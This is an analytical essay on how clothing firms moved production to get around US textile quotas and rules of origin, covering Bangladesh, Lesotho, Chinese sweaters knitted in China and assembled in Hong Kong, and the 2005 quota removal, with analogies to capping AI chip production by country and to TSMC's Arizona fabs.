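| Part of the business | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, sewing and finishing | Bangladesh | Bangladesh |
| Technical supervision | Korean specialists, alongside the trainees | Mostly Bangladeshi staff |
| Fabric | Imported | About 60% local for woven garments, 95% for knitwear |
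| Finding buyers | Daewoo | Bangladeshi traders and exporters, or the buyers' own agents |
| Design | Foreign buyers | Mostly foreign buyers |

Fabric production lagged because spinning and weaving need much more capital than sewing. At the end of the 1990s, Bangladesh still spent about 70% of its garment export earnings on imported materials, according to Banglapedia. But the US counted the whole garment as Bangladeshi under its quotas, so Daewoo could avoid Korea's limit by relocating the comparatively cheap final stages without moving its textile mills. A national allocation of AI chips would have a similar weakness if it assigned each chip to the country that did the step that was easiest to move.

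Trade rules that required local cloth gave factories a stronger reason to move fabric production. Under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, clothing normally had to use American or African fabric to enter the United States duty-free, but the poorest countries were temporarily exempt. Nien Hsing responded by planning a complex in Lesotho that would spin, weave and dye denim as well as sew jeans. The company expected it to employ about 5,000 people and to be ready by June 2004, roughly three years after the announcement. Desh's much simpler plant had taken 21 months, including eight for training.

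### How much was due to quotas

Low wages would have drawn some of these factories abroad without any quota. In 2000 a clothing worker earned about $5.10 an hour in Hong Kong or South Korea, compared with $0.90 in Mauritius and $0.60 in Sri Lanka. Bangladesh had also begun exporting before Daewoo arrived. Reaz Garments, a former Dhaka tailoring business, shipped 10,000 men's shirts to a Paris firm in 1978, two years before Desh's first shipment. Bangladesh would probably have developed some export industry anyway, though perhaps later and more slowly.

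Wages alone do not explain where production went. Mottaleb and Sonobe point out that Turkish wages were much higher than those in the Philippines, but Turkey's garment industry grew quickly while the Philippines' declined. Quotas are the best explanation where production moved to a more expensive country, as it did from India to Nepal. In Bangladesh, the quota and low wages favoured the same decision, so the case history cannot be used to separate their effects.

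The surviving record also overrepresents successes. Rhee and Belot chose eleven export successes and call their evidence anecdotal, so their paper doesn't show how many similar contracts failed. UNCTAD mentions some failures, such as a Sri Lankan garment maker in Kenya that shut down and two others that merged, but does not report what their plants had cost or how much their owners lost. Desh's $1.3 million factory shows that a move could be cheap and fast, but not what a typical move cost or how often one paid off.

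## What trade statistics show

Economists can separate the effect of quotas from other reasons for moving production because quotas varied by product, while a country's wages, ports and politics affected all its garment factories. If quotas on China pushed production into Africa, African exports should have grown most in the garments for which China had used up its quota, and shrunk when the quotas ended. The statistics partly support both predictions, but estimates of how much trade was due to quota hopping vary widely.

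### How little room China had

China had a stronger motive than most exporters to use other countries' access to the American market. Brambilla and colleagues find that its quotas were tighter than most and harder to adjust. The United States stopped their growth in 1994 and allowed only small increases afterwards. In 1997 China could shift no more than 5% of a quota between product groups and 3% between years, while Bangladesh and Jamaica could shift 7% and 11%. China still adjusted 92% of its quotas between 1984 and 2004, and every quota at least once after 2000.

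Brambilla and colleagues also cite estimates by Francois and Woerz of the hidden export tax that the quotas created. For 2002, the estimates are 67% for Chinese clothing and 5% for Indian clothing. Francois elsewhere gives a lower figure for China, 43 to 48%, so the level is uncertain, but the gap between the two countries is too wide to be measurement error alone.

### Following Chinese clothing through Africa

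The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) allows a useful comparison because it required only some countries to make garments from African or American fabric. The poorest countries needed only to assemble the garments. South Africa and Mauritius generally had to follow the fabric rule, though Mauritius had a temporary exemption in 2005. Botswana and Namibia had to follow it until 2003.

Rotunno, Vézina and Wang (2013), in *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports*, used these differences to look for Chinese clothing that reached the United States through Africa. For each clothing product, African country and year from 1996 to 2008, they recorded four things:

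- the value of US imports of the product from that country
- the value of China's exports of the same product to that country
- China's fill rate for the product in the United States
- whether the country was exempt from the fabric rule.

If Chinese firms were sending nearly finished clothes through Africa, African countries should have imported the same products from China that they exported to the United States. The link between these imports and exports should have been strongest where China's quota was full and the African country was exempt from the fabric rule. Chinese firms with unused quota had less reason to ship through Africa, and factories in South Africa, which was not exempt, could not use Chinese inputs and still claim the American preference.

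The statistical model compares each country's trade in a product with its usual trade in that product. It also removes the effects of anything that changed all of a country's clothing exports in a given year, such as a shift in the exchange rate, leaving only the differences between products within the same country and year.

Exemption from the fabric rule raised the value of clothing exports to the United States by around 15% and the quantity by around 20%. The gain was larger in products for which China's quota was nearly full. A full Chinese quota strengthened the link between an African country's exports to the United States and Chinese shipments of the same product more in exempt countries than in others. The coefficient for this difference is 0.063 for trade values, with a standard error of 0.028, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

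| | China had no quota limit or left its quota unused | China's quota was full |
|---|---|---|
| Country exempt from the fabric rule | +0.7% | +5.6% |
| Country under the fabric rule | −0.9% | −0.5% |

Quota hopping predicts this pattern, but 5.6% is a small effect for a doubling of shipments. If African factories had passed on everything they received from China, the effect would have been far larger. Africans presumably bought many of the Chinese clothes themselves. The data are also sparse, since almost 95% of the observations record no exports to the United States. The model is therefore better evidence that Chinese clothing reached the United States through Africa than of how much did.

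The result holds under several changes of method. When Rotunno and colleagues dropped every case in which both trade flows were zero, only 23,553 of the 140,246 observations remained, but the coefficient rose to 0.084. It was 0.059 when they added Chinese goods re-exported through Hong Kong.

They also replaced China's exports with those of Belgium, France, India, Italy, South Korea and Turkey in turn. None of the six produced a significant positive coefficient, which suggests the link did not just reflect African countries importing more clothing in general. India's coefficient, 0.051, is close to China's but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the test cannot exclude a similar Indian route. The test also omits Taiwan, whose firms owned many of the factories in Lesotho.

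### How much work Africa did

Chinese firms could have shipped either cloth for African workers to cut and sew or garments that needed only finishing. To find out which, Rotunno and colleagues estimated the textiles required for each African country's exports, using the US input-output table, which records how much yarn and fabric each type of garment needs. Countries that needed more textiles did not import more of them from China, and if anything imported slightly less. The economists conclude that Africa received nearly finished clothes and did only the last steps of assembly.

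This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the trade link. African factories may have used materials differently from American ones, and they could buy fabric from other countries. Rotunno and colleagues cite a survey of 23 Kenyan clothing manufacturers, all of which imported fabric from parent companies in China, Pakistan, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Sri Lanka. Trade figures also cannot show whether Kenyan workers sewed a garment or it only received a Kenyan label. Sewing it in Kenya was legal, but false labelling was customs fraud, which inspectors had to detect in the factories.

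Rotunno and colleagues used their model to estimate how much smaller exports would have been if every country had faced the fabric rule, if China had faced no quotas, or both.

| Country | Clothing exports counted, US$ million | Share due to lax fabric rules | Share due to quotas on China | Share due to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 139 | 45% | 38% | 64% |
| Kenya | 1,636 | 30% | 24% | 45% |
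| Madagascar | 1,731 | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Lesotho | 2,759 | 13% | 11% | 23% |
| Mauritius | 888 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| South Africa | 500 | 0% | 2% | 2% |

In the paper's country figures, direct transshipment averages about 28% of clothing exports, weighted by exports, across the twelve AGOA countries in the full list, and about a third without Mauritius and South Africa. These averages do not support the abstract's statement that it may account for around half of AGOA countries' clothing exports. The quotas alone account for about 14%.

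Rotunno and colleagues call even these shares back-of-the-envelope calculations. The shares are estimates of how much trade depended on the two policies, and that trade may include clothing that African factories made without any Chinese garments.

### Transshipment or subsidy

Edwards and Lawrence (2010), as summarised by Rotunno and colleagues, explain the same boom differently. In their model, quotas on China raised American prices, which acted as a hidden subsidy to African assembly, whether or not the African factory had any connection with a Chinese firm.

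The subsidy favoured factories that made cheap clothes and added little value themselves. Quotas limited the number of garments rather than their value, so they tended to add the same amount to the price of every garment in a category. Suppose they add $2 to a pair of trousers. A factory that imports most of the materials and adds $2 of work receives a subsidy equal to the value it adds. If it also made the fabric and added $6 of value, the subsidy would be only a third of that. The $2 is also a larger share of the price of an $8 pair of trousers than of a $25 pair. According to Edwards and Lawrence, this is why Lesotho exported cheap clothes that used a lot of fabric and involved little local work.

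Both explanations predict that Africa would specialise in the products that China could not freely sell. Rotunno and colleagues cite a finding that 99% of exports from the five most successful AGOA countries were in products subject to US quotas on India and China. They also find a link with imports of finished clothing. This gives some support to transshipment, because a subsidy to sewing should increase imports of cloth. But a subsidised African factory could also buy part-made garments from China, so both explanations may be true of the same factories.

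If Edwards and Lawrence are right, a cap on only some chip-producing states could raise output in the others even if no chipmaker moved.

### The removal of quotas in 2005

The end of the quotas on 1 January 2005 created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare products whose quotas had restricted trade with products whose quotas had not. Governments had set the date ten years earlier, so the timing was not a response to market conditions in 2005. US tariffs hardly changed that year.

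China's textile and clothing exports to the United States rose by 39% in quantity that year, according to Brambilla and colleagues. Exports of the newly freed products rose by about 270%, and by 330% where China's quota had been binding the year before. Within the newly freed group, exports fell from most other regions:

| Region | Change in quantity of newly freed products sold to the US, 2005 |
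|---|---|
| China | +271% |
| European Union | +64% |
| South Asia | +20% |
| Southeast Asia | 0% |
| North America | −14% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −16% |
| East Asia outside China | −24% |
| Former Soviet Union | −61% |

Combined exports from all countries except China fell by only 2%, while total US imports of these products rose by 14%. On these rounded figures, the other countries' combined loss was roughly an eighth of China's gain. Most of the extra Chinese clothing therefore added to American imports rather than replacing imports from elsewhere. The 2% fall probably understates how much business other countries lost to China, because many of them were also freed from quotas on the same day.

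Part of the 14% rise might have happened anyway, but its size suggests that the quotas were still holding down total imports in 2004, even after three decades of relocation. By analogy, limits on some chip-producing countries could hold down world output for years even while new factories opened elsewhere.

Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, found that prices of Chinese goods with binding quotas fell by 38% in 2005, while prices of goods without them changed little. Their price index adjusts for shifts between cheap and expensive products within a category, so the fall does not simply reflect Americans buying cheaper kinds of clothing. Before the fall, prices of the quota-bound goods were about 61% above their new level, so the incentive to produce outside China's quotas had been large.

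Not all of that gap was quota rent. Bernhofen, Upward and Wang (2017), in *Quantity Restrictions and Price Adjustment of Chinese Textile Exports to the U.S*, repeated the exercise with Chinese customs records, which identify the exporting firm. They compared 98 products that lost a binding quota with 374 that had no binding quota in 2004. Their main estimate is that prices fell by 25%, with alternative estimates from 18% to 36%. About half of the fall came from new exporters and new products, and less than a third came from firms cutting prices on products they already sold.

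China had favoured established exporters when it handed out licences, which probably kept some cheaper producers out of the American market. An established exporter therefore earned less per garment from the shortage than the 38% fall implies. Bernhofen and colleagues' estimate may also be lower because they excluded the products on which the United States imposed new limits later in 2005. Prices had fallen fastest in those products.

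The new limits applied from the middle of 2005 in some categories, so 2005 was not a full year of free trade. Some analysts also believe that Chinese firms rushed goods out early in the year because they expected new quotas and wanted them to start from a higher base. The figures for cotton trousers are consistent with this. China's quota was 2.4 million dozen pairs in 2004, it exported 18.4 million dozen in 2005, and its limit for 2006 was 19.7 million dozen. If firms did rush exports for this reason, the 2005 surge exaggerates how much they would have sold under permanently free trade.

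### Why South Asia kept its share

India, Pakistan and Bangladesh had binding quotas of their own and could make clothes cheaply enough to benefit when those quotas ended. Harrigan and Barrows (2006), an earlier version of the price study with the same title, gives the figures for the twenty largest suppliers of textiles and clothing to the United States, nine of which show the pattern.

| Supplier | Share of its 2004 exports under binding quotas | Change in export value, 2005 |
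|---|---|---|
| China | 18% | +45% |
| India | 36% | +28% |
| Bangladesh | 35% | +19% |
| Pakistan | 42% | +14% |
| Hong Kong | 50% | −14% |
| Taiwan | 19% | −19% |
| South Korea | 28% | −22% |
| Mexico | 0% | −7% |
| Canada | 0% | −5% |

South Asian suppliers cut prices on products that had been under binding quotas, by about 9% in India and Bangladesh and 18% in Pakistan. Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea also lost their quotas, but Harrigan and Barrows suspect these suppliers were too expensive to compete with China. The three had sold so much to the United States partly because they held large quotas from earlier decades. Mexico and Canada had no quotas to lose, so the end of the quotas brought them only more competition.

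South Asia's success was uneven. Brambilla and colleagues find no statistically significant change in exports from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh in the products for which China's quotas had been binding. Their exports might have grown faster if China had stayed under quota.

The two studies seem to disagree about exporters other than China. Brambilla and colleagues write that exports fell from virtually all countries, while Harrigan and Barrows conclude that most other exporters did not suffer. The findings differ mostly because the studies measured exports differently. Brambilla and colleagues looked at 143 countries' exports of the products where China had been most restricted, and gave each product equal weight. Average exports fell in 102 countries, significantly in 54, and rose significantly in only eight. Harrigan and Barrows looked at twenty large suppliers and weighted products by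 value. Quantities rose for fourteen suppliers, but export earnings fell for twelve because prices were falling.

### What happened to Africa

Lesotho's exports to the United States nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004, to $455 million, and its number of textile and clothing factories grew from 21 to 47. In 2005 its exports fell by 14%. Employment fell by 30%, to 35,000 workers, and a quarter of the factories closed. In the products where China's quotas had been binding, Lesotho's exports fell by an average of 43%. Even at its peak, Lesotho supplied only about half a percent of American textile and clothing imports.

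The timing fits both quota hopping and the subsidy explanation, but the export losses did not occur where the transshipment estimates would suggest. Botswana and Kenya have two of the highest estimated shares of trade due to quotas and lax fabric rules, at 64% and 45%, yet neither had a significant fall in 2005 in exports of the products in which China had been restricted. South Africa's share is only 2%, but its exports of those products fell by an average of 62%.

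One year of data is a limited check, and an average that weights small and large products equally can mislead. The South African rand also rose in value, making the region's exports more expensive. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the estimates as a reliable ranking of countries.

Ayoki (2017), in *The impact of multi-fibre agreement phase-out on Sub-Saharan Africa's textiles and clothing*, goes further and finds no clear evidence that the end of the quotas was a major cause of Africa's decline. He notes that tariffs and the new limits on China make the effect hard to trace. His working paper is weaker evidence than the other studies because it relies on broad export trends, while they can separate products with tight quotas from the rest.

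Africa's clothing boom is an imperfect test of quotas because of AGOA's tariff exemption. The model used by Rotunno and colleagues removes any benefit shared by all of a country's clothing in a given year. But if products with tight quotas also had higher tariffs, duty-free access would have helped those products most, and the model cannot fully remove that effect.

The fall in 2005 is somewhat better evidence than the rise, because the duty exemption continued after the quotas on China ended. It shows that duty-free access alone was not enough to keep many of Lesotho's factories open, but not that quotas alone would have brought them there. A factory moving to a country whose clothing was subject to the ordinary US tariff would have needed a correspondingly larger quota rent for the move to be profitable.

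## How origin rules were tightened, and what they could not catch

A quota on Chinese sweaters works only if customs officers can tell which sweaters are Chinese. By the early 1980s many firms knitted sweaters in one country and assembled them in another, so a sweater's nationality depended on the rule of origin, the legal test that assigns a product to a single country. The United States rewrote this test for textiles twice in seven months, in 1984 and 1985, and Congress changed it again in 1994. Each version moved some products from one country's quota to another's, but none could stop a firm from avoiding a quota by moving all its production to another country.

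### One sweater, two quotas

Workers in southern China knitted the fronts, backs and sleeves of sweaters to their final shape. Factories in Hong Kong then joined the pieces, finished the sweaters and packed them for the United States. *The Implementation of the Country of Origin Regulations* (Gill, 1987) attributes this division of work to the gap between China's and Hong Kong's quotas. *The Multifiber Arrangement, 1980-84* (Sweet, Cook and colleagues, 1985), a report for the US International Trade Commission, lists the 1984 limits in million square yards of fabric, the unit the United States then used.

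| Type of sweater | China's limit | Hong Kong's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| Wool | 3.8 | 17.6 |
| Man-made fibre | 22.8 | 44.9 |

Hong Kong could sell the United States more than four times as many wool sweaters as China could. Sweet and colleagues add that Hong Kong reportedly made about 80% of its knitwear from pieces knitted in southern China.

The older American test, substantial transformation, assigned a product to the last country where it became a new and different article. A 1908 court ruling required the new article to have a distinctive "name, character, or use". Joining the panels in Hong Kong passed the test because it turned loose pieces into a sweater, so US customs counted the sweater against Hong Kong's quota.

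Suppose China has filled its wool quota and Hong Kong has not. If a Chinese factory knits sweater panels and joins them itself, American customs holds the sweaters in a warehouse for the rest of the year. If the factory sends the panels to Hong Kong for joining, the sweaters can enter at once and count against Hong Kong's quota of 17.6 million square yards. Chinese knitters have then sold more than China's quota allows, without anyone lying about where the work took place.

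### The interim rules of 1984

American knitwear makers considered this a loophole and pressed the Reagan administration to close it, but a recent court ruling, *Cardinal Glove* (1982), stood in the way. Workers in Haiti had sewn gloves from panels made in Hong Kong, and the Court of International Trade, which hears American customs disputes, held that the sewing had substantially transformed the panels. The gloves therefore counted as exports from Haiti, and the US agreement with Hong Kong did not cover them. In *Mast Industries, Inc. v. Regan* (DiCarlo, 1984), the same court recorded the government's complaint that this ruling had "severely jeopardized" its textile agreements.

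In May 1984 President Reagan ordered the Treasury to revise the origin rules to stop exporters from circumventing the agreements. The Customs Service published interim rules on 3 August, effective 7 September. The Service exempted goods that importers had ordered before 3 August if they left for the United States by the end of October.

The new test required both a new and different article and a substantial manufacturing operation. To judge whether an operation was substantial, officials compared the article before and after it, looking at matters such as labour costs, time, complexity and skill. Four kinds of work could never be enough by themselves:

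- simple combining or packaging
- joining finished component parts, for example by sewing or looping
- cutting cloth along lines already marked on it
- dyeing, printing and other finishing.

Joining Chinese panels in Hong Kong was now on the excluded list, so the sweaters counted against China's quota. But the second exclusion also covered ordinary garments. If a shirt was cut in one country and sewn in another, its origin was now the country that cut it, even where sewing was most of the work. Gill writes that importers with goods already on order sometimes found that the cutting country had no quota left, or that a licence there was ruinously expensive. Other importers liked the change because the cutting country had more unused quota than the sewing country.

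Hudgins (1984), in *New Textile Import Rules*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, pointed out that the rules also failed to specify the origin of a product assembled in one country from parts made in two others. Importers had to declare the country and cost of every stage of production, back to the unspun fibre. Hudgins thought many exporters could not obtain this information, and that requiring it would encourage the fraud the requirement was meant to prevent. At least eleven governments protested, including those of Hong Kong, China, South Korea and Mexico. The association of American clothing manufacturers also protested, and Hudgins suspected that its members depended on imports themselves.

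### The final rules of 1985

Customs relaxed its rules in March 1985. The final version, in force from 4 April, again treated a garment as a product of the country that assembled it, provided workers there did substantial sewing or tailoring on all the cut pieces. The exception was a sweater whose panels had been knitted to shape in a single country. Joining those panels in a second country did not make the sweater a product of that country, even if workers there also washed, dried and mended it.

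| How the garment is made | Charged to, before September 1984 | Under the interim rules | Under the final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels knitted to shape in China, joined in Hong Kong | Hong Kong | China | China |
| Pieces cut from cloth in China, sewn into a tailored jacket in Hong Kong | Hong Kong | China | Hong Kong |

The difference makes some industrial sense, because turning flat cloth into a jacket takes a good deal of skilled sewing, while most of the work in a sweater is done once its panels have been knitted to shape.

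The rules covered US island possessions, such as Guam, as well as foreign countries. Sweaters assembled in Guam from Chinese panels therefore counted against China's quota. Officials had also closed a similar route through the US mainland. Loose sweater parts had once entered the United States under miscellaneous customs headings, but in 1983 and 1984 the government added more than 1,500 customs codes for clothing. Some of them identified these parts so that officials could charge them to the sweater quotas.

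For most other garments, the second change reversed the first. Gill notes that importers who had found quota in the first country now had the wrong paperwork, and some were again bound by contracts for goods they could not import. Garment firms can send their next order elsewhere within months, but seven months of shifting rules still caused them serious trouble. A chipmaker would need to know how an agreement would count its output before committing money to a fab.

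Quotas and labels also followed different rules for a few years. A sweater assembled in Hong Kong from parts knit in China could count as Chinese under the quota without needing a Chinese label. Customs ended this in 1990 by extending the quota test to all purposes. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's ruling *Country of origin of sweaters* (1990), importers including Gap had to name China as the origin of such sweaters from 29 June. The label could read "Knit in China. Assembled in Hong Kong", but not "Assembled in Hong Kong from parts knit in China", because the second wording gave the origin of the parts rather than of the sweater.

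### Importers and Hong Kong fight back

Importers and retailers, including Laura Ashley and Liz Claiborne, had sued as soon as the interim rules appeared. They said they had organised production around a long-established test and denied that this was circumvention. They said the rules could cost $1.6 billion or more in retail sales, and cited a Hong Kong government estimate that $700 million to $800 million of the territory's yearly clothing trade with the United States would be affected. The US government answered that exporters that had filled their quotas were sending nearly finished goods abroad for trivial work. It blamed such practices for a 25% rise in textile imports in 1983 and a 41% rise in the first half of 1984.

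DiCarlo ruled for the government in October 1984. As Gill explains the decision, Congress had given the president power to carry out textile agreements, and *Cardinal Glove* did not stop him from using that power to issue a new origin rule. Because the rules concerned foreign affairs, Customs did not have to ask for comments before issuing them. A second *Mast Industries* case reached an appeals court in 1987, after the final rules had replaced the interim ones. The judges said courts should accept Customs' reading of its own rules unless it was clearly wrong. They called the older case law "the source of evil that the regulation was meant to correct".

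Hong Kong had more success in Geneva, at least on paper. After American officials stopped some of its woollen sweaters, it complained to the Textiles Surveillance Body, which supervised agreements under the MFA. Citing GATT sources, Raghavan (1984) reported in *Textile Body Rules Against U.S. Rules of Origin* that the body ruled unanimously for Hong Kong that December. The United States had not consulted Hong Kong before acting. The body held that a country could write its own origin rules, but could not use them to take away an exporter's ability to fill a quota it had already negotiated. It recommended talks to restore the balance.

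The body's recommendations were not binding, and the final rules still counted the disputed kind of sweater against China's quota. But Gill reports that by 1987 the US agreements with China and Hong Kong had both been amended to compensate for the new rules. The origin rule had cut the practical value of Hong Kong's sweater quota without changing the figure in the agreement.

### Should an origin rule be neutral?

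Gill, a New York lawyer making the importers' case, argues that an origin rule should assign a product the same origin whatever trade policy a government is pursuing. Firms rely on the rule when they plan, and it governs many products, so a change aimed at one of them disturbs the rest. In his view, if the agreements with China and Hong Kong contained a loophole, the United States should have negotiated amendments to close it.

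He found some support in two 1987 court decisions on steel, *Ferrostaal* and *Superior Wire*. In each case, steel came from a country that had agreed to limit its exports to the United States and was processed further in a second country that had no such agreement. The American government wanted to count the steel against the first country's limit. The judges refused to adjust the ordinary origin test to widen the restrictions, and in *Ferrostaal* they assigned the steel to the second country. Textiles had a special origin regulation, but steel did not. *Ferrostaal* therefore let steelmakers avoid an export limit by processing steel in a second country, which the textile rules no longer allowed sweater makers to do.

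The enforcers replied that a neutral origin test can make a quota ineffective. If joining finished panels is enough to change a sweater's origin, China's quota limits only the sweaters that Chinese factories assemble themselves. Those factories can then knit more panels for assembly abroad as long as another country has spare quota. Customs officials said they wanted to stop exporters from using other countries' quotas in this way.

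Gill's remedy, amending two agreements, would have been gentler on importers. But it would have required the consent of both governments, and it would not have stopped Chinese panels from going to a third place, as the glove panels had gone to Haiti. A general rule covers the same evasion everywhere. The interim rules were written too broadly and did much more damage than the final version, which singled out one process but applied to every country. Gill's argument is strongest on notice, because the government could have given importers far more warning without weakening the rule.

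The government's claim that circumvention explained the import boom is less convincing. In February 1986 the Treasury sent President Reagan a report on textile imports, which survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Textiles (1 of 6)*. Imports covered by the MFA had roughly doubled since 1980, an increase of about six billion square yards. The Treasury traced it to these sources:

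| Source of the imports | Share of the increase, 1980–85 |
|---|---|
| Other countries with US textile agreements | 35% |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea | 26% |
| Rich countries, except Japan | 25% |
| China | 11% |
| Newcomers to the textile trade | 3% |

The rich countries faced no quotas, and the growth from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea was mostly in products that had no limit at the time. This breakdown suggests that most of the increase came from trade the agreements did not restrict. It does not rule out circumvention, because some of these goods may have been partly made in countries whose quotas were full.

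### Congress writes its own rule

In December 1994 Congress wrote textile origin rules into law in section 334 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which implemented the treaties that created the WTO. The U.S. Customs Service's *Rules of Origin for Textile and Apparel Products* (1995) set out the detailed regulations the following September. The new rules applied to goods that entered the country from 1 July 1996, so this time importers had about nineteen months' notice from the law's passage. Importers could use the old rules until the start of 1998 for goods under contracts signed before 20 July 1994, if they had filed the contracts with Customs in time.

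Under the new law, yarn originated in the country where it was spun, and cloth in the country where it was woven or knitted. A garment assembled wholly in one country generally originated there. A sweater knitted to shape still originated where its panels were knitted, so one made from Chinese panels counted as Chinese wherever they were joined.

The biggest change was to cloth. Under the 1985 rules, cloth woven in one country could count as the product of another if it was dyed and printed there and went through at least two further finishing steps, such as bleaching and shrinking. Section 334 ended this, so a mill with no quota left could no longer sell cloth under another country's quota by having it printed there. Six of the 43 parties that commented on the draft regulations argued that substantial finishing creates a new product, and three made a similar argument about embroidery. The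 U.S. Customs Service replied that the law left it no choice.

Customs still had to decide when a garment counted as knitted to shape. Previously, one major part knitted to shape was enough. The draft regulations required shaped pieces to make up almost the whole outer surface, and the final version lowered this to at least half, not counting details such as patch pockets. A fixed share is easier to apply than a general test of substance, but manufacturers also know how much shaping they can use before the rule applies. If a garment has shaped panels on 45% of its surface and cut cloth on the rest, it falls outside the knitting rule, and its origin can move to the country that sews it.

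The law also made an exception for one country, Israel, whose textiles remained under the old practice unless both governments agreed to change it. Gill had warned about this kind of politics in origin rules.

India later challenged section 334 at the WTO, claiming that the United States was using origin rules to protect its textile industry. In 2003 a panel rejected the complaint because India had not proved its case. The American rules therefore stayed in force until the quota system ended.

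### Ramie and silk

Exporters could also avoid a quota without moving production, by changing the fibre. The early MFA left out silk, linen and ramie, a plant fibre similar to linen, so manufacturers made blends that contained enough of these fibres to fall outside its limits. The Treasury report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library describes these blends as engineered to avoid the quotas. American imports of clothing made from the uncovered fibres rose from 80 million square yards in 1983 to more than 500 million in 1985, about a tenth of the volume of clothing that the MFA covered.

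No origin rule could have helped, because such a garment could come entirely from China and be truthfully labelled as Chinese. Officials sometimes needed slow and expensive laboratory tests to establish which fibres it contained. The Treasury urged negotiators to widen the agreement, and they did in 1986, but by then exporters had been selling outside the limits for several years.

### What inspectors could find

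Every origin rule depends on someone checking the declared origin. Because quotas differed by country and product, a small change in the paperwork could get a shipment through. In the Treasury's example, if the quota for men's cotton shirts from India was full, an importer could falsely declare them as shirts from Bangladesh, as shirts of man-made fibre, or as women's shirts.

In 1981 Customs set up special task forces, called Operation Tripwire, to look for such fraud. Sweet and colleagues report that by September 1984 the operation had seized $40 million of goods that were counterfeit, misdescribed, underweight or sent through a second country to evade quotas, three-quarters of it in the previous twelve months. By early 1986 Customs had $242.5 million of textile imports under investigation, some dating back to 1981. For comparison, the United States imported $16 billion of textiles in 1985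 alone.

These figures measure enforcement better than fraud. Some of the suspected shipments may have been honest, and other, fraudulent shipments went unnoticed. More seizures may mean only that more officers were looking. The Treasury did not try to estimate how much of the trade was fraudulent.

It had better data on goods that entered after a quota was full. Excluding disputed figures for Hong Kong and Japan, these amounted to 58 million square yards from 1980 to 1985, or 0.1% of textile imports. Mistakes by American officials accounted for 53% of them. Customs could therefore count goods against a limit quite accurately once it knew which limit applied. Determining the right limit was harder, because the evidence was often in a foreign factory. American investigators found it difficult to work abroad without the host government's full support, and the Treasury recommended that future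 agreements require exporting countries to share information and assist investigations.

A host country may have little reason to help, because it gains jobs and export income from goods that pass through it. But false origin claims can use up quota that its own factories need.

### Relabelled, reworked or relocated

Officials often used "circumvention" for several practices that need different remedies. The sweater trade can be used to tell them apart.

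| What the firm does | Example | Origin under the 1985 rules | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labelling | Chinese factories knit and join the sweater, but the papers name Hong Kong | China | Inspection |
| Thin processing | Chinese factories knit the panels and Hong Kong factories join them | China | A stricter origin rule |
| Full relocation | A factory in a third country knits and joins the sweater | The third country | A quota on that country |

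False labelling is fraud under any origin rule. Inspectors can look for it by comparing a factory's declared exports with its machines, workers and records. If a workshop declares that it knitted a million sweaters but has no knitting machines, for example, the declaration is false.

Whether thin processing is legal depends on the rule. Before September 1984 an importer could truthfully declare a sweater made from Chinese panels as a product of Hong Kong, but the rule change made that declaration false. A stricter rule therefore gives inspectors more false declarations to detect, and the finished sweater may look the same whether its panels were made in China or Hong Kong. This difficulty is a more serious practical objection to the tighter rules than Gill's point about neutrality, and it supports Hudgins's warning about fraud.

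A stricter rule can also lead firms to relocate more of their production. Once joining the knitted pieces no longer determined a sweater's origin, a firm that wanted to use Hong Kong's quota had to knit there as well. Similarly, fabric rules in Africa led a Taiwanese jeans maker to plan its own spinning and weaving in Lesotho. Each additional stage a rule requires makes moving more expensive, which will deter some firms, but those that can afford it will move more of the industry than before.

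Moving all production to another country satisfies even the strictest origin rule. If a Hong Kong company opens a factory in the Dominican Republic that spins the yarn, knits the panels and joins them, the sweater is a Dominican product and its label is true. The United States could limit such sweaters only by setting quotas country by country, which it did even for very small exporters. In January 1984 it limited women's wool sweaters from the Dominican Republic to about 291,000 square yards, less than a tenth of China's quota for wool sweaters. In November 1984 it signed an agreement with the Maldives that covered only wool sweaters.

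The timing of new limits favoured firms that moved their orders. White House guidelines issued in December 1983 set out when officials should presume that imports were disrupting the market. One condition was that a single supplier's shipments had reached 1% of American production of the item. Another was that total imports of the item had grown by more than 30% in a year or equalled at least 20% of American production. The Commerce Department's monthly list of imports that met the guidelines usually had about 100 cases. Its staff recommended action on 20 to 30 of these, and the interagency committee then voted. The Treasury report attributes part of the growth in imports from new suppliers to importers who tried to stay ahead of the committee by moving their orders to suppliers that had no limits on their shipments.

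When a quota did follow, the MFA required it to be at least as large as the country's shipments in the twelve months ending two months before the United States asked for talks. If the two countries already had a textile agreement, negotiations typically began 20% above that level, so a new host that had shipped one million square yards of sweaters in those twelve months would start from about 1.2 million. China and Hong Kong kept their own quotas, so the host's quota added to the total.

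## Whether a fab can be moved as a garment factory was

Desh Garments spent $1.3 million and took 21 months to go from a contract to working sewing lines. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in Arizona, and its first fab there began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC was investing $65 billion in that fab and two others on the site, or about $22 billion each. A chipmaker that had used up its national allocation would need roughly 17,000 times Desh's money and more than twice its time to move. It could not switch countries from one order to the next to find spare quota, as clothing importers did. It might still move, because AI chips earn far more than shirts and TSMC is already building abroad without a cap.

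### From an empty site to normal output

A fab needs a large plot, permits, and a steady supply of electricity and very pure water. TSMC has bought a second large parcel in Arizona for more fabs. In January 2026 it was still applying for permits for a fourth Arizona fab and a packaging plant, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. By late July it had started preparing the site for the fourth fab, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Power supply can give a company its own reason to build elsewhere. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, has said he worries about whether Taiwan's supply will keep up with the company's expansion, although the economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry.

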